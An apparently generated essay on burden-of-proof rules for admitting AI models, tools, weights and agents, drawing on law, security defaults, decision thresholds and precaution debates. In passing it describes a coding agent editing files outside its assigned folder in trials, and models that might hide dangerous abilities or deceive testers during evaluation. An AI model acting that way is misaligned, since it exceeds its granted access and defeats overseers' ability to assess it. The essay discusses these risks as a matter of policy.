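# Where the Burden of Proof Should Sit When Admitting AI Components into Systems

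## What it means to admit a component and to carry the burden of proof

Organisations build AI systems largely from components that others made, such as a model from one company, a search tool from another, or an agent that works through a task on its own. Deciding whether to let a component into the system is an admission decision. The evidence about a new component is usually incomplete, so the outcome often depends on the burden of proof, which is a rule set in advance about who must supply evidence and who loses if there isn't enough.

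Two firms can agree on all the facts about a component and still make opposite decisions because they place the burden of proof differently. Suppose both are considering the same new coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to write, run and change software by itself. Neither has tested it, but both have the same report from an outside tester. The agent did competent work on 200 trial tasks, but in three of them it edited files outside its assigned folder, and the testers could not tell whether it had overstepped or whether they had set its permissions carelessly. Nobody has shown that the agent is safe or that it is harmful. The first firm keeps a component out until someone shows that it is safe, so the agent stays out. The second admits a component unless someone shows that it is harmful, so it lets the agent start editing its code.

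Something very close to this happened in *Schaffer v. Weast* (O'Connor, 2005), a US Supreme Court case. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the special education his Maryland school district offered him was inadequate, and they wanted the district to pay his private school fees. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden of proof on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief.

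O'Connor added that very few cases are so evenly balanced, and it's true that the burden of proof changes nothing when the evidence clearly favors one side. But the burden seems likely to matter more often for AI components, because a firm may be deciding about an agent that came out last month, while a school hearing concerns a child whom several people have already evaluated.

### Four admission decisions

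Admission takes four main forms in AI, which differ in what changes hands and in how much of it anyone can take back.

Deploying a model means putting it into service for users, usually over the internet, from machines that its developer, the organisation that trained it, controls or rents. Users get the model's answers but not the model itself. The developer can switch the service off quickly but cannot take back code or advice that users already have.

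Connecting a tool means letting a model call an outside program, such as a customer database or a payment service. The decision usually falls to the integrator, the organisation that builds other people's components into its own product. The model can then do whatever the tool does, and whoever runs the tool receives what the model sends and supplies text that the model will read and may act on. Data already sent through the connection is hard to take back, even though the connection itself is easy to cut.

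Releasing weights means publishing the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run the model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer can delete the download page but not other people's copies, so this admission is permanent in practice.

Delegating to an agent means giving it authority to act on someone's behalf, with access to accounts, data or money. The owner can cancel the agent's permissions, but payments, sent messages and any authority the agent has passed on are harder to undo. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem for human users in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding paper of computer security from 1975. They noted that to find out whether a user could read a file, one must check whether he has access, then whether he may change the list of people with access, then whether he may change who may change that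 list, and so on. They also saw that withdrawing access from someone in the middle of a job is awkward, since letting him finish may expose a sensitive file and stopping him may wreck the work. Both problems also arise with an agent that can open accounts or start other agents.

### Burden, standard, presumption and bill

A legal treatise that O'Connor quotes ranks "burden of proof" among the slipperiest terms in law. The term is confusing partly because it covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* reproduces the Black's Law Dictionary definition, which includes both.

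Usually one party carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, but they can fall on different parties. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary from an American law book, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions the accused must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Similarly, if a researcher reported that a deployed model leaks private data, the researcher would have to produce a working example, and the developer would then have to convince the integrator that the leak is closed. The standard for production is much lower than the standard for persuasion. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) notes that it is sometimes described as a mere "scintilla of evidence".

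The standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be, is a separate matter. In *Addington v. Texas*, another Supreme Court opinion, Burger (1979) describes three standards. Ordinary civil disputes use the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. Criminal trials require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts almost all of that risk on society. The "clear and convincing" standard falls between these two, and courts use it for matters such as fraud and deportation. A firm choosing software to summarise its meetings could sensibly apply the ordinary civil standard and accept a model that probably makes few errors. A developer about to release the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen has reason to require proof closer to the criminal standard.

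*Addington* also shows that a standard of proof can be too high. Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard, because a wrongly confined person loses far more than the state does. But it declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Burger wrote that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never meet that standard, and people who badly needed treatment would go without it. It is similarly difficult to prove that a computer system is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, because proving it has been met would require showing that every possible threat had been anticipated. A firm that requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a capable general-purpose model will never do serious harm has in effect banned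 such models, and it should state the ban openly.

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, express the standard of proof as a threshold T, where the court accepts a claim if it believes its probability exceeds T. Suppose the first firm reads the report on the coding agent and concludes that the agent is 70% likely to be safe enough. The firm should admit the agent if T is 50% but not if T is 95%. It has required proof of safety in both cases, so "the developer must prove safety" does not settle much until someone says how much proof is required.

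Hay and Spier show that the standard does not also settle the burden. Even if T is above 50% and no evidence comes in, the party making the claim does not necessarily lose. Imagine that both sides in a lawsuit hold a videotape of the disputed event, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. A defendant whom the tape clears will play it, so if nobody does, the court can conclude that the tape is damning, whether T is 1% or 99%. An integrator who tells a large developer that it will sign nothing without the test logs can interpret silence in the same way. It should be slower to do so with a hobbyist who wrote a small tool, because the argument assumes that the evidence exists, that both sides know its contents and that it is easy to present, and the hobbyist may never have run a test.

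In Hay and Spier's model, the side without the burden of proof presents no evidence, even when the evidence favours it, because presenting evidence costs money and cannot improve its position. Likewise, the developer of the coding agent has no reason to pay for a second round of tests once the firm has admitted the agent.

A presumption moves the burden once someone has established a particular fact. For example, under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties but does not keep it off the market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and Article 52 allows it to argue that its model is an exception. If its arguments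 do not convince the Commission, the classification stands. This is a heavier burden than a presumption normally imposes in American civil cases. Under Rule 301 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the party facing the presumption must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion does not move.

Assigning the burden of proof does not determine who pays for the evidence. The Schaffers had to persuade the judge, but parents in their position could get an independent evaluation of their child at public expense, and could recover their lawyers' fees if they won. An AI regime could likewise require a developer to prove safety while a public institute pays for the tests, or it could leave the burden with critics and make the developer fund their work.

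### What happens when nobody produces evidence

The simplest way to identify a system's default is to ask what happens to a component when no evidence arrives. The component stays out under default-deny and comes in under default-allow. If an unexamined tool starts working as soon as an employee installs it, the system is default-allow, even if it has a long written policy on balancing risks and benefits.

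Some such rule is unavoidable. Lord Hoffmann explained in *In re B (Children)* (2008) that a court must treat a disputed event as having either happened or not, and that the burden of proof resolves any remaining doubt. Admission can be partial, as when a firm lets the coding agent work only on a copy of its code with no network connection, but the firm is then making separate decisions about the copy and the live code, and each needs a default.

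In computing, default-deny goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder, who list "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles and credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They state the principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" and give two reasons for it. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer if those objects are inaccessible by default. Second, faults are easier to detect. A faulty permission mechanism tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a faulty exclusion mechanism tends to admit someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed.

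This second reason is a good one for files and passwords, where the person refused access notices the refusal. It is weaker for a new AI model that a regulator or a cautious firm keeps out altogether, because people who would have benefited from it may never learn what they missed.

There is also the objection that denying access is not always safe. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. But people inside must be able to get out, and a door that failed shut in a fire would trap them. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that the usual reading of the principle may no longer suffice for connected devices, cars and planes. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving a hospital's records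 to a new database could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. The objection seems right, but it applies mostly to components already in use. Saltzer and Schroeder also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

Security staff apply the two defaults with lists. An allowlist (formerly "whitelist") names what may run and blocks everything else. Conventional antivirus software uses a blocklist (formerly "blacklist"), which names what may not run and permits everything else. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the US standards agency NIST, add a "graylist" of items that nobody has yet established as benign or malicious. The burden of proof is a rule about the items on the graylist, which an allowlist blocks and a blocklist permits.

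Allowlists do better than blocklists against unknown threats, but someone has to maintain them. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend them for high-risk environments and consider them most practical on centrally managed machines with a steady workload. CyberDefenders' *Application whitelisting* also describes allowlists as stronger than blocklists but harder to run. An allowlist needs more than a filename to identify a program, because an attacker can give a malicious file the same name. The NIST guide therefore prefers digital signatures combined with cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints of a file's exact contents. An integrator that reaches a model over the internet has no file to fingerprint, and the developer can change the model without changing its name.

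Which default suits a given component depends mainly on what each kind of mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it.

### Proof before admission and proof after harm

The proof discussed so far is given before a component is admitted, either as test results or as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The alternative is to admit the component and settle responsibility if something goes wrong, as under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person need not show that the manufacturer was careless but, according to Chambers' *Defective by design*, must still prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Manufacturers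 typically know far more about their products than injured people do. To partly offset this, the directive presumes in certain circumstances that the product was defective, as Stone, Zogby and Castro note in *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive*.

Real regimes mix the two kinds of proof. A developer needs no licence to put a general-purpose model on the European market, so entry is almost unrestricted. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. But the Act also lets the Commission have such a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The burden of proof therefore shifts between parties over a model's life. The provider must rebut the presumption of systemic risk, the Commission must justify a recall, and an injured user must prove the defect.

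People disagree about how much the later stages can accomplish. The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability, then withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back.

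One of the gaps appears when people delegate tasks to an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that, under this directive, a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when it loses money. Clients of JPMorgan, the American bank, bear the losses its AI agent causes. Such a client could prove exactly what went wrong and still recover nothing under the directive.

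## How the costs of error and reversibility decide the default

Whoever decides about a component can make two mistakes. Refusing a safe component forgoes the good it would have done, a benefit B. Admitting a harmful one causes a loss L. If p is the probability that the component is harmful, admitting it is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average, while refusing it is worth zero. Admission comes out ahead only when

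p < B / (B + L)

If a component is safe, admitting it gains B = 1, and if it is harmful, admitting it loses L = 99. Admission is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below B/(B + L), which is 1% here. For a component that is 2% likely to be harmful, the expected value of admission is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1.00, so it should stay out even though it is 98% likely to be safe.

Only the ratio of L to B matters. If both were ten times as large, the threshold would still be 1%. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) makes the same point about criminal trials. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, so they don't by themselves justify the strict criminal standard, though lawyers often cite them in its defense. Likewise, someone who wants to keep an AI model out of a hospital can't rely on the setting alone and has to argue that the harm from a bad model would far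 exceed the benefit from a good one.

Standards of proof imply judgements about this ratio. "More likely than not" is the right standard for a single decision only if B and L are equal. A firm that wants to be 95% sure a coding agent is safe before admitting it in effect treats admitting a harmful agent as 19 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Kaplow observes that agencies that license future conduct seldom use the more-likely-than-not standard, presumably because it so obviously leaves out the stakes. A driving examiner should want more confidence in someone who will carry hazardous substances than in an ordinary driver. A regulator may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if it helps them greatly and the side effects are mild.

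Medicine has used the same arithmetic for decades. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, which is for doctors who must decide whether to treat without further tests. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

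### From the threshold to a default

The default matters when nobody has submitted evidence about a component, as happens in many admission decisions. In those cases, p is only a prior, an estimate from experience with similar components before anyone has examined this one. The default should be to exclude the component if the prior is above the threshold and to admit it if the prior is below. In Kaplow's model of licensing, the default is immaterial because the tribunal always has some evidence to weigh and the default only breaks ties.

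The gap between the prior and the threshold also determines how much evidence it takes to overturn the default. To bring p from 2% down to 1%, the evidence must be about twice as likely to come from a safe component as from a harmful one. Praise from an existing customer may well fall short, since a component that fails rarely but badly will have happy customers too.

Testing components first can do better. Suppose a test catches 90% of harmful components and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 components like this one, 980 are safe and 931 of those pass. Of the 20 harmful ones, 2 pass. A component that passes therefore has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful, well under the 1% threshold. Admitting only the components that pass is worth 0.931 − (0.002 × 99), or about 0.73 per component, before subtracting the cost of the test. Most of the 67 components that fail are safe, but it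 is still right to refuse them all because 27% are harmful.

If the integrator can spot trouble early and remove the component before most of the damage happens, L is at most 9 and the threshold rises to 10%.

| Policy | Worth if L = 99 | Worth if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Admit untested | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| Test, admit if it passes | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The default has changed from deny to allow, although nobody has learned anything new about the component. Testing now helps by only 0.11, so a test is worth requiring only if it costs no more than that, compared with 0.73 when L was 99.

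So a firm that wants a more permissive default can make the component easier to remove instead of gathering more proof. But this caps L only if someone is watching the component, has the authority to switch it off, and can do so before the main harm is done. No such cap is possible for published weights or for records already sent to a tool.

### The value of waiting

The threshold formula compares admitting now with refusing for good, but often a third choice is to wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this choice for the development of wild land. Development cannot be undone, so leaving a valley wild for now keeps both options open. If people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The argument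 does not depend on risk aversion.

Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and waiting might bring new information.

The effect can be large. Keep B at 1 and L at 99, but suppose the component is 0.5% likely to be harmful. That is below the 1% threshold, and admitting it now has an expected value of 0.50. Suppose also that waiting a year reveals whether it is harmful but loses a tenth of the benefit. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.495 and gives up about 0.10 of benefit, so its expected value is about 0.90. When waiting is an option, immediate admission makes sense only if p is below about 0.1%, a tenth of the original threshold.

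This helps the case for refusing at first, but it depends on Arrow and Fisher's assumption that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Some information about AI components does arrive that way, for example when outside researchers publish new attacks on similar models. Other faults may show up only when real customers use the component for real work. If nobody uses it, a year of waiting reveals nothing about those faults and loses a year of benefit.

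In that situation a limited trial is usually better than waiting. Suppose the integrator gives the earlier component, with p = 2%, to a twentieth of the users, that harm is proportional to the number of users, and that the trial reveals whether the component is harmful. A harmful component then causes a loss of 99/20, so the expected loss is about 0.10. If the trial causes little delay, the whole plan is worth about 0.88, compared with −1.00 for admitting the component to everyone at once. But a trial only works if its failures stay inside it, so it suits an agent on a test account much better than a file that anyone can copy.

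Admitting a component can become hard to reverse. The OECD describes "dedicated" investments, such as fishing fleets, which owners cannot easily convert to another use. An integrator that rebuilds its whole product around one company's model has made a similar commitment, and may no longer be able to afford to remove a component it could once have switched off in a minute. Refusal and delay can also be irreversible, since patients who would have benefited from a diagnostic tool this year may not be helped if it arrives next year.

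### Defaults that draw out information

A default can give a developer a reason to share what it knows about its component. In 1989, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" for a contract rule deliberately made unwelcome to one party so that the party will disclose information to avoid it. Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a miller sued a carrier for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court held that the carrier did not owe lost profits unless it had known of the special circumstances. This rule gives a customer with unusually high stakes a reason to tell the carrier in advance.

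Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, applies the idea to public regulation and adds that a harsh default can make firms produce new information as well as disclose what they already know. His main example is California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to listed carcinogens unless they can show that the risk is insignificant, meaning no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

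Polluters could not be sure whom they had exposed or whether a court would find their warnings adequate. But the law also lets a state agency set numerical limits, and a business that stays within the limit for a chemical does not have to warn anyone about it. Companies therefore had an unusual reason to help the regulator set limits and supply the data for them, and California had set nearly 300 by the time Karkkainen wrote. David Roe, who co-wrote the law, credits it with an 85% fall in emissions of carcinogens to the air between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. He is not a neutral judge, and a federal programme that made companies report their toxic releases may explain part of the difference.

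The running example shows how a penalty default could sort AI components. Suppose a developer would gain 0.4 from admission and must pay for the test itself. A developer that knows its component is safe has a 95% chance of passing, so its expected gain before paying for the test is 0.38. One that knows its component is harmful has a 10% chance, so its expected gain is 0.04. If the test costs between 0.04 and 0.38, only developers with safe components will apply. Under default-deny, a developer's failure to apply is therefore evidence that its component is harmful. Under default-allow, the developer of the harmful component gains 0.4 without having to disclose anything.

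The sorting fails if developers don't know whether their own components are safe, which may be common with new models. A penalty default then works only in the other way Karkkainen describes, by giving developers a reason to find out.

Who holds the missing fact also matters. The developer probably knows more about p, but the integrator often knows more about L. A hospital that connects a general-purpose model to its drug pumps knows how bad an error would be, while the model's developer may not know that the pumps exist. *Hadley* suggests putting the unwelcome default on the hospital in this case. For instance, the developer's terms could exclude medical devices until the customer declares the use.

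A harsh default has less effect if officials will not apply it. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has a rule headed "No data, no market". As quoted by ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, the rule bars companies from making or selling substances in the EU until they have completed any registration the law requires. According to *No data, no market… really?*, regulators depend so heavily on industry for information and resources that in practice they compromise with companies, which weakens the rule.

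### How a standard changes what arrives

So far p has been a fixed property of the component. But developers know the standard before they build, and it affects what they build. Kaplow mainly objects that traditional standards of proof take behaviour as given. They depend on how likely it is that the person in court did something harmful, not on how many people would have acted differently under another rule. A rule that makes liability easier to establish deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones, because people worry that a court will punish them by mistake. The best standard depends on how many acts of each type it prevents and how much harm or benefit those acts would have produced.

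For decisions about future conduct, such as licences, something like B/(B + L) is enough if people would apply whatever the standard. However, Kaplow treats many real licences as mixed cases because people invest before they apply. Students train for years to become doctors, and drug companies spend heavily on research, knowing that their applications may fail. The right standard is then a weighted average of the one for applications already made and the one that best shapes behaviour beforehand. Admitting AI components looks like a mixed case too.

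This can mislead anyone who reviews an admission rule by its results. Suppose L is 99, the test costs 0.45, and the test deters developers so well that they now fix most harmful components before submitting them. Only 0.5% of submissions are harmful. A reviewer would calculate that admitting everything untested is worth 0.50, while testing is worth 0.90 minus 0.45, or 0.45. The test looks wasteful, so the reviewer abolishes it. Developers then stop fixing their components, p returns to 2%, and each admission is worth −1.00. Kaplow makes a similar point about criminal defendants' protections against abusive governments. If those protections deter most abuse, the trials that still take place can make the standard of proof seem too high.

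Chilling is just as real, because the developer who stood to gain 0.4 will not pay 0.45 for a test, even if it is certain that its component is safe. The developer never submits the component, although testing it would have been worth about 0.28 to everyone combined. Reviewers will not count this as a wrongful refusal, because there was no application. Whether this loss justifies a weaker standard or a subsidised test depends on who should pay for proof.

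### Where the rule comes under strain

The 2% in the example is an assumption with no data behind it. Kaplow argues that decision-makers should not hesitate to use priors, since no sensible doctor would read a test result without considering how common the disease is. But doctors can estimate that from a great many past patients, and no comparable count exists for a type of agent that appeared last month.

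A decision-maker often doesn't need an exact figure. de Rooij and colleagues give formulas for two further thresholds, between which a test is worth doing because its result could change the decision. In the running example with L at 99, testing is the best policy for any p between about 0.06% and 8.8% if the test costs nothing, so people who disagree about p by a factor of a hundred can still agree to test. A costly test narrows the range, and at p = 0.1% testing adds only about 0.04. The calculation also assumes that the test's error rate is known, which is hard to establish for new kinds of harm.

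Intuition is a poor substitute for the calculation. Weighing benefits and harms gives a threshold of about 2–3% for treating one form of tuberculosis, yet most doctors in the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review said they would want to be 20–50% sure a patient had the disease. One likely reason is that doctors mind harm caused by treatment more than harm caused by leaving a patient untreated. In a small study in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the participants' intuitive threshold was 52.5%. The doctors may also have been weighing real pressures that the formula omits. Still, an official who approves AI components has a similar reason to be too strict, because a harmful component she admitted will be traced to her, while a safe one she refused probably won't be.

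The formula also treats p, B and L as separate numbers. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes medical cases where probabilities and outcomes depend on each other, and capable AI agents probably belong in that category. An agent with more access can do more useful work and more damage. A firm that takes B from the vendor's most ambitious demonstration and L from a cautious pilot will get a threshold that makes admission much too easy.

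Very large losses cause a different problem. With the test in the example, testing and then admitting is worth more than refusing only while L is below about 465. If L were 10,000, the test would have to catch more than 99.5% of harmful components instead of 90%. If L has no upper limit, the threshold is zero and only certainty is enough. That would forbid nearly everything, including components that might prevent a catastrophe. If refusing could also cause an unlimited loss, the formula gives no answer.

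One solution is to set an explicit limit on the probability of the worst outcomes. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* reports that US nuclear operators must show that the risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. If the second limit is read as a threshold of the form B/(B + L), it treats the harm from a large release as about a million times the benefit of running one reactor for a year. People can argue about whether that figure is too high or too low, which they cannot do with infinity. The approach seems right for AI as well, although a limit of one in a million is useful only if someone can measure risks that small.

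Many admissions together can be riskier than the same admissions taken one by one. Suppose 100 firms each admit a component with p = 2% and L = 9. Each admission is worth 0.80, so together they are worth 80. If the risks are independent, about two of the components will be harmful, and ten or more harmful components are extremely unlikely. But if all 100 run on the same underlying model, there may instead be a 2% chance that they all fail at once. The expected value would still be 80 if each loss stayed at 9, but the losses would probably be larger. L was 9 only on the assumption that a firm could quickly replace its component, and 100 firms looking for a replacement in the same week may not find one. If L returns to 99, the same 100 admissions are worth −100.

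No single firm would see this in its own calculation, so someone has to set a limit for the group, such as a cap on how many hospitals may depend on one model. Sharing a model does make a thorough, expensive test much easier to justify, because one test covers all 100 firms, but any flaw the test misses also reaches all of them.

Finally, B and L may belong to different people. Suppose the developer and its customers receive the whole benefit of 1 but would bear only a twentieth of the loss of 99. Their own threshold is then about 17%, so they would admit the component at 2%, even though society's threshold is still 1%. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies must then show that they meet it. This arrangement makes sense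 when most of the loss would fall on outsiders, but much less sense when a firm is risking only its own files.

A regulator that counts everyone's losses must still decide whether to simply add them up. Kaplow's standard is the welfare of all members of society, so enough small gains can outweigh a serious loss to a few people. Someone whose medical records leak through a component that makes an assistant faster for strangers might reasonably object, even if the sum is correct. If the people at risk have no say and will get no compensation, a fair threshold seems to be lower than B/(B + L), but the formula can't determine how much lower.

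## The argument that developers should prove safety, and the objections to it

People who want default-deny for AI usually have the most capable models in mind. In early 2023, some in the field thought a company should be free to deploy a model if an outside team had looked for dangerous abilities and found none. In a short forum post, *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) objected that this put the burden on the wrong side and proposed that developers prove safety to a government body, as drug companies must. A year later, in *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a proposal for regulators. Under their proposal, the absence of clear evidence of danger is not enough to admit a system.

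Taken together, the post and the paper make this argument:

1. The most capable AI systems could cause harm far greater than the benefit of having them sooner.
2. Outsiders may be unable to detect the danger in advance.
3. Developers know the most about their systems and have the most money and skill for testing them.
4. Therefore, before building or deploying such a system, a developer should have to show that its risk is below a level that a regulator has set.

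Wasil and colleagues give examples of such levels, which they call illustrative. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Under the threshold formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies that the harm is about 100,000 times as large as the benefit. Wasil and colleagues don't specify a unit for these limits, such as per developer or per year, and the choice matters a lot. If 1 in 100,000 is the limit for each developer each year, ten developers could together impose a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade.

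### Premise 1: the harm could be severe

Akash compares the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity with the benefit of getting safe AI a few years or decades earlier, and in that framing caution seems to have almost no downside.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues against the strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk. He thinks it gives no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who rejects a new medicine protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease, so the principle, read literally, forbids both approving the medicine and rejecting it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems usable because people overlook some of the risks, since they mind losses more than missed gains and worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar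 ones.

Commenters on *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post that used the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its model, raised a similar worry. One objected that the FDA has often kept out medicines that were comparatively safe and highly effective, and suggested aviation as a model instead. Another replied that aviation is too easy a case, since too much safety there mostly costs money and few people complain. Too much caution about a drug can lead to deaths, and this commenter expected AI regulators to face the same problem as the FDA.

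Affirmative safety is milder than the principle Sunstein attacks. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of his case, distinguishes a weak principle, limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage, from a strong one without that limit, which also reverses the burden of proof. Wasil and colleagues reverse the burden only for high-risk systems, and they accept some risk. However, their thresholds do not account for the benefits of a particular model, so a model that speeds up vaccine research would have to meet the same limit as one that writes advertisements.

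Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong version, partly because it makes clear that firms must research the risks of their products. An article in Lawfare replies instead that when nobody can put a probability on a possible catastrophe, policymakers can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. It gives AI as a prime example of such a case.

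Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, agrees that maximin is sometimes rational and borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With one option, you either win $100 or get shot. With the other, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second. But that choice is obvious only because being shot is intolerable and the extra $50 hardly matters. The benefits of AI may matter a great deal. Someone who would die of a disease during a ten-year delay has lost much more than $50, and Sunstein counts the loss of potential "miracles" among the main objections to maximin. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so the premise doesn't apply to software that summarises meetings. It looks strong for a system that could plausibly help to cause a catastrophe, if the delay is short, but it weakens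 as the delay gets longer.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours default-allow, thinks precaution also keeps people from discovering new benefits. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) sets out his view that precaution treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". If people learn what a technology is good for by trying it, a developer that must justify its product beforehand can't cite uses its customers haven't invented yet.

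History gives some support to the case for open experiment. The US has required proof of safety for new drugs only since 1938, and lawmakers left most other inventions alone until harm appeared. But those inventions include leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT. People quickly found uses for these and took decades to establish that they were harmful.

Supervised trials are a possible compromise between the two sides. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that they are a poor fit for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, because these models have so many uses that nobody can credibly identify the consequences of misjudging them. Trials of a single use, such as booking a hospital's appointments, seem more promising, but they can't show that the model is safe for other uses.

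### Premise 2: outsiders may not detect the danger

Akash argues that outside testers may miss a danger because dangerous abilities may appear suddenly and a model may hide them during testing. Akash grants that progress may instead be gradual and failures easy to notice, but considers it reckless to rely on that.

An obvious objection is that developers may be unable to prove safety either, much as the Supreme Court feared in *Addington* that states could never prove a psychiatric diagnosis beyond a reasonable doubt. One commenter on the post argued that enforcing such a standard as written would ban all AI development. If officials enforced it loosely, he expected it to be worse than useless, because developers might submit a six-thousand-page "proof" that only large companies could afford to write, or prove something narrow, such as that the model never produces a racial slur.

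Akash replied that regulating AI this way is quite different from banning it. But according to a footnote to the post, nobody yet has a concrete answer about what evidence would be enough, and "we should err on the side of caution" until companies can prove safety. For the most capable models, that sounds like a conditional ban.

In their 2024 paper, Wasil and colleagues listed several kinds of evidence, including a model's behaviour, its internal workings and how it was trained. But they wrote that current systems were highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, that research on individual neurons and circuits had not yet produced results that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that few formal guarantees existed for the most advanced models. A developer could hardly have used such evidence to show that a risk was below 1 in 100,000.

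Another commenter suggested replacing "burden of proof" with "burden of evidence". A developer would then report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model and that it had found no problems. This avoids the ban, but it is close to the arrangement Akash objected to, except that the developer, rather than an outside team, searches for problems and finds none.

Nuclear power suggests a better answer, which is that a burden of proof on operators can work before anyone has good estimates of risk. Papadatos, writing for the risk-management group SaferAI, compares today's mostly qualitative AI risk management to nuclear safety before 1975, when quantitative risk models began to transform it. By then, American regulators had been licensing commercial reactors for well over a decade. SaferAI has built nine quantitative risk models of AI-enabled cyber attacks as a first attempt. Carnegie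 Endowment (2024) warns that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and proposes releasing risk-management practices early and improving them with use.

The ban objection therefore seems decisive against requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and nearly decisive against setting a numerical limit that nobody can measure. It is much weaker against requiring developers to present their case first, with the best evidence they can get.

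Regulators could also require the wrong kind of proof. Another commenter argued that catching a deceptive model may be harder than training one that isn't deceptive, because the tester faces a capable adversary. If the law treated passing an outsider's behavioural tests as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to work on preventing deception. Akash agreed that regulators should also accept evidence about how a developer trained its model.

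### Premise 3: developers know the most

Only the developer can supply that kind of evidence, which supports this premise. Akash also expects developers to have more money and expertise than any outside auditor, and better access to the newest models.

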